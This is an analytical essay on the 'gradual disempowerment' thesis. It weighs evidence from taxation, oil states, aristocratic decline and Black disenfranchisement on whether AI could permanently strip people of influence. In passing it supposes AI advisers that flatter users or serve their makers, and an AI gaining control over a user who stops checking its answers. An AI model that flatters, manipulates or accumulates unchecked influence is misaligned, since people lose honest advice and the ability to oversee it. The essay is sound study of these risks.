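A government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the government just as it stops depending on them. The government would gain economic influence over citizens who had lost theirs over it. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens gains power over what they read.

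In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics keep shifting the problem from one institution to another. They expect the state to fix the economy, democratic culture to fix the state, and markets or laws to fix the culture. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all of them assume that some other institution still needs people.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, proposes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the state give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that they depend less on yearly payments. One commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Citizens who live on investments still need a government that won't confiscate those investments.

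Davidson also asked why the economy, the state and culture shouldn't keep one another in good order, since they start out that way. This is a strong objection, because influence can spread between institutions in either direction, and people with secure incomes are better able to defend their votes. Kulveit and colleagues show that a remedy can backfire, but not that it usually would.

The argument depends on three claims: that each adopter gains by replacing people with AI, that these replacements together remove people's influence, and that people can't get it back. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others.

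### Does each adopter gain?

People already pay for AI, and some would pay more to keep up with others, like the parents who offered more when they thought other teenagers used it. But half of American users would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month, so the benefit to most people is still small. The argument works only if the gains become large enough that people who refuse can't compete.

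People could lose the means of refusal before AI can replace them completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AIs. Those teams could win business by working more efficiently, even if their results reflect people's values less well.

Expecting AI to replace a job can also reduce the number of people who train for it. Students who think AI will soon read medical scans may train for something else, which would leave hospitals with fewer specialists and more reason to buy the AI. In the 2026 models of delegation, people who already use AI lose skills in a similar way.

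The claim that adopters gain is therefore the best supported of the three for particular tasks, but it is much less certain for whole firms and governments. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help, including AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### Does paying taxes give people a say?

It is harder to test whether people lose influence when institutions stop needing them, because no state has ever stopped needing people altogether. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also questions how well institutions serve people today. If ordinary people already have little influence, they have less to lose to AI, but they are also less able to correct its effects.

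The best-known historical evidence concerns taxes. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European rulers who needed money and soldiers for their wars had to bargain with their subjects, which helped make states more responsive. This fits much of the history of England's Parliament, which used its control over taxes to win concessions from kings. But rulers could also collect taxes by force, so people don't necessarily get a say when rulers need their money.

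In 2004, the political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea on data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries were more likely to become democratic when taxes rose relative to what the government provided in return, but not when taxes rose relative to people's incomes. This suggests that people demand a say when they think they are getting a bad deal, and that a government could avoid such demands by charging little and providing a lot.

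Jonathan Weigel's 2020 study provides better evidence of cause and effect. The government of Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods where most residents had never paid a formal tax. Residents there became about five percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit an evaluation of the government. The experiment shows that taxing people can make them demand more influence, but not that the government gave them any, or that people who already have a say would lose it if their taxes stopped.

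### The dispute over oil

A *rentier state* gets much of its income from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as a model of what AI profits could do to governments everywhere.

Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries relying on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil could keep taxes low and spending high, they could pay for larger security forces, and their people were less likely to move into the kinds of skilled work that often come before democracy.

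Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries can't separate the effect of oil from the effects of other differences. Kuwait and Denmark differ in far more than their oil, and Kuwait might have been a monarchy without it. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data going back to 1800 and found no sign that each country became less democratic as its own dependence on resources grew. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many versions of their analysis suggested that resources helped democracy.

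Andersen and Ross replied that this method assumes oil had the same effect throughout those two centuries. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry and received far more of the money. When Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and allowed the effect to change at that point, they found that oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democratic afterward.

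Andersen and Ross's point about timing is persuasive, because oil can't end a government's dependence on taxpayers if foreign companies keep the profits. But it limits their evidence to a few decades in which a lot else changed in the countries concerned. The oil evidence therefore moderately supports the idea that a government with its own income can put off sharing power.

It gives less support to the idea that an existing democracy would lose power to such a government. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. *Is Progress Inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Canada, Australia and Botswana among other countries that combined resource wealth with inclusive institutions. The post also claims that basically no countries became less liberal after finding resources. Whether that is true depends on the period considered, since Venezuela's democracy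 broke down in this century after decades of oil exports.

Oil also replaces only some of what a state needs from people. Oil money can pay for police, but the state still needs people to do the policing. Qatar may be the closest existing case, because gas and oil largely fund its government and foreigners do most of the work. Its citizens pay no income tax, receive generous benefits and have little power over their rulers. Their disempowerment looks relative, not absolute. Qatar's rulers still need their citizens' loyalty, but a government with automated police might not.

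### Who would own the machines?

Davidson accepts that most people could lose power, but doubts that everyone would. People own today's firms, so AI that makes those firms more profitable makes their owners richer. Competition gives owners a reason to let AI run their businesses, but not to let it keep the profits. If AIs did earn wages, competition among them could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people.

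His rough guess is that a world in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what its users want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The estimate matters less to a resident of the town than it might seem, because the resident loses his say whether control passes to an AI or to its owner.

Kulveit answered that people can own something in name without controlling it. British monarchs once had a large say in how to spend tax money. The tax authority still collects it in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in how to spend it. Kulveit expects governments and companies to build AIs that serve those institutions instead of the people nominally in charge.

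Another commenter objected that British kings did not drift into a ceremonial role. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully. This is a good objection, because Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario doesn't need a violent loss of power. But the commenter added that writers had persuaded some aristocrats to give up power willingly, which is closer to what a culture full of AI-made writing might do.

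Some critics point out that losing power need not make people poorer. The Industrial Revolution reduced the British aristocracy's power as a class but did little material harm to individual landowners. According to a textbook published by Macmillan, a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land in the mid-nineteenth century. If AI makes everyone much richer, a smaller say in collective decisions might be a fair exchange.

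However, the aristocrats lost power slowly. They owned land that a growing population needed for food, and for most of the century they dominated Parliament, where they made many of the laws that protected that land. The comparison is reassuring for large shareholders, but most people today own little besides their ability to work, so they would have much less to protect them if AI made that ability worthless.

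### Would there be time to respond?

A sudden takeover might end before anyone could react, but Davidson argues that a gradual loss of influence would give people years to understand the problem, with AI advisers to help them. He also thinks the leaders of a few governments and companies could cooperate, because they would deal with each other repeatedly and have strong reasons not to lose control.

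Gradual change helps only if people notice it while they still have enough leverage to act. Suppose they lose 5% of their remaining leverage each year and need at least half of the original amount to win a reform. They can win one until about the fourteenth year. If they recognise the problem after losing a third of their leverage, they have about six years to organise. If rising incomes hide the problem until they have lost 45%, they have about two years.

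AI advisers may not be as much help as Davidson hopes. Kulveit points out that powerful companies and governments will build the most capable ones, and asks whose interests those advisers will serve. Davidson himself describes how honest advice might become scarce if customers prefer an AI that flatters them and companies therefore stop selling one that warns them about the companies' own products. He finds this coherent but unlikely, since employees would still want truthful AI for themselves.

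One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might understand the danger and still fail to cooperate, because they would have to agree on how to divide the gains. Some might knowingly accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a century and left an AI in charge afterwards. Each such bargain would put pressure on other leaders to do the same.

The most developed criticism published in 2026 concerns ordinary people rather than leaders. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as resistance from people who lose work or status. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers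 were. Jedlička expects open conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has harmed, with different results in different countries.

Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without resistance is improbable. But he acknowledges that the effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and resistance can fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt and expect AI-equipped security forces to make it harder. So timing matters a lot. The screenwriters won limits on AI while studios still needed them, and a strike by people whom AI can already replace would probably achieve much less.

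If one country limits AI to protect its citizens' influence and another doesn't, the second may become richer and stronger. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mostly as temporary measures unless many countries adopt them together.

### Resisting or accommodating rule by algorithm

The philosopher John Danaher raised a related worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), about whether public decisions are legitimate rather than how much leverage people have. Suppose a tax office uses a program to choose whom to investigate, and it catches more fraud than human officials did. If nobody can understand how it chooses, people can't take a meaningful part in a decision that affects them, even if they still vote for the government that bought the program.

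Danaher considered two responses. The first, *resistance*, is to keep such programs out of public decisions. But if the programs really are better, people must accept more fraud, or in other cases more deaths, in order to keep taking part. The second, *accommodation*, is to let the programs in and try to stay involved. Experts might review the programs, or each citizen might have a digital assistant to help explain them. Danaher doubted that this would be enough. A reviewer may be unable to follow a very complex program, and a citizen who relies on an assistant to explain it has to trust the assistant as well.

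He concluded that neither response was likely to succeed without giving up other things people value in public decisions. This may be too pessimistic, because people don't have to choose one response for everything. A town could let a program schedule its rubbish collection and still keep people in charge of its budget and election rules. The difficult cases are decisions that matter a great deal and that the program makes much better than people do.

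Danaher's argument also shows how a town could lose its say but keep the power to take it back. The residents might be free to dismiss the system every year but never do so because their own decisions would be worse. Davidson thinks it could be a serious mistake to keep decisions away from an AI that is more competent than people and shares their aims. Whether such a town has lost anything depends on the earlier dispute about being governed well, but any loss is reversible as long as the residents could still run things themselves.

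### What would make the loss permanent?

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count disempowerment as permanent only if people hand over important decisions, lose meaningful control of them, and then lose every realistic way to regain it. Handing over decisions isn't enough, because people may still have the right to overrule the AI, a replacement for it, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

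*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally examines how one person could lose control to an AI that can only talk. The AI gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how fast that happens. A pre-launch test that only looks for dangerous individual answers would therefore miss the problem. For example, suppose a user checks every answer at first, and each one that seems fine makes her 1% less likely to check the next. After 300 such answers, the chance that she checks the next one is about 5%. But she could start checking again after a bad mistake, so this explains how she loses control better than why she would never regain it.

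In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) claims that institutions could pass a point of no return as governments spend money and expert staff on visible crises, leave more decisions to AI, and gradually lose the people who could have made or challenged those decisions. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the level needed for recovery within 15 to 20 years. Measures such as giving people a way to contest decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it.

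These dates are not good forecasts. The model includes a threshold below which rebuilding human capacity becomes too expensive, so its results can't show that real institutions have such a threshold. Sahoo's proposed remedy is more useful. Governments would protect the budgets of institutions that plan for the long term, and would require people to deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI is faster. This would cost something every year but keep people in practice at governing.

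A society can take away a group's votes even while it needs the group's labour. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896, and new voting rules had cut the number to about 1,300 by 1904, although the state's economy still relied on Black workers. *Is Progress Inevitable* is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that a group is very hard to exclude once a society has included it.

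Black Americans in the South regained those votes about sixty years later, with help from federal courts and Congress. They also had things to withhold. In Montgomery, Alabama, where they made up about three-quarters of bus passengers, they stopped riding for more than a year starting in 1955, which cost the bus company most of its fares. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose their say when nobody in power needs their fares, work or taxes. No group in history has recovered from that position, though no whole society has fallen into it either.
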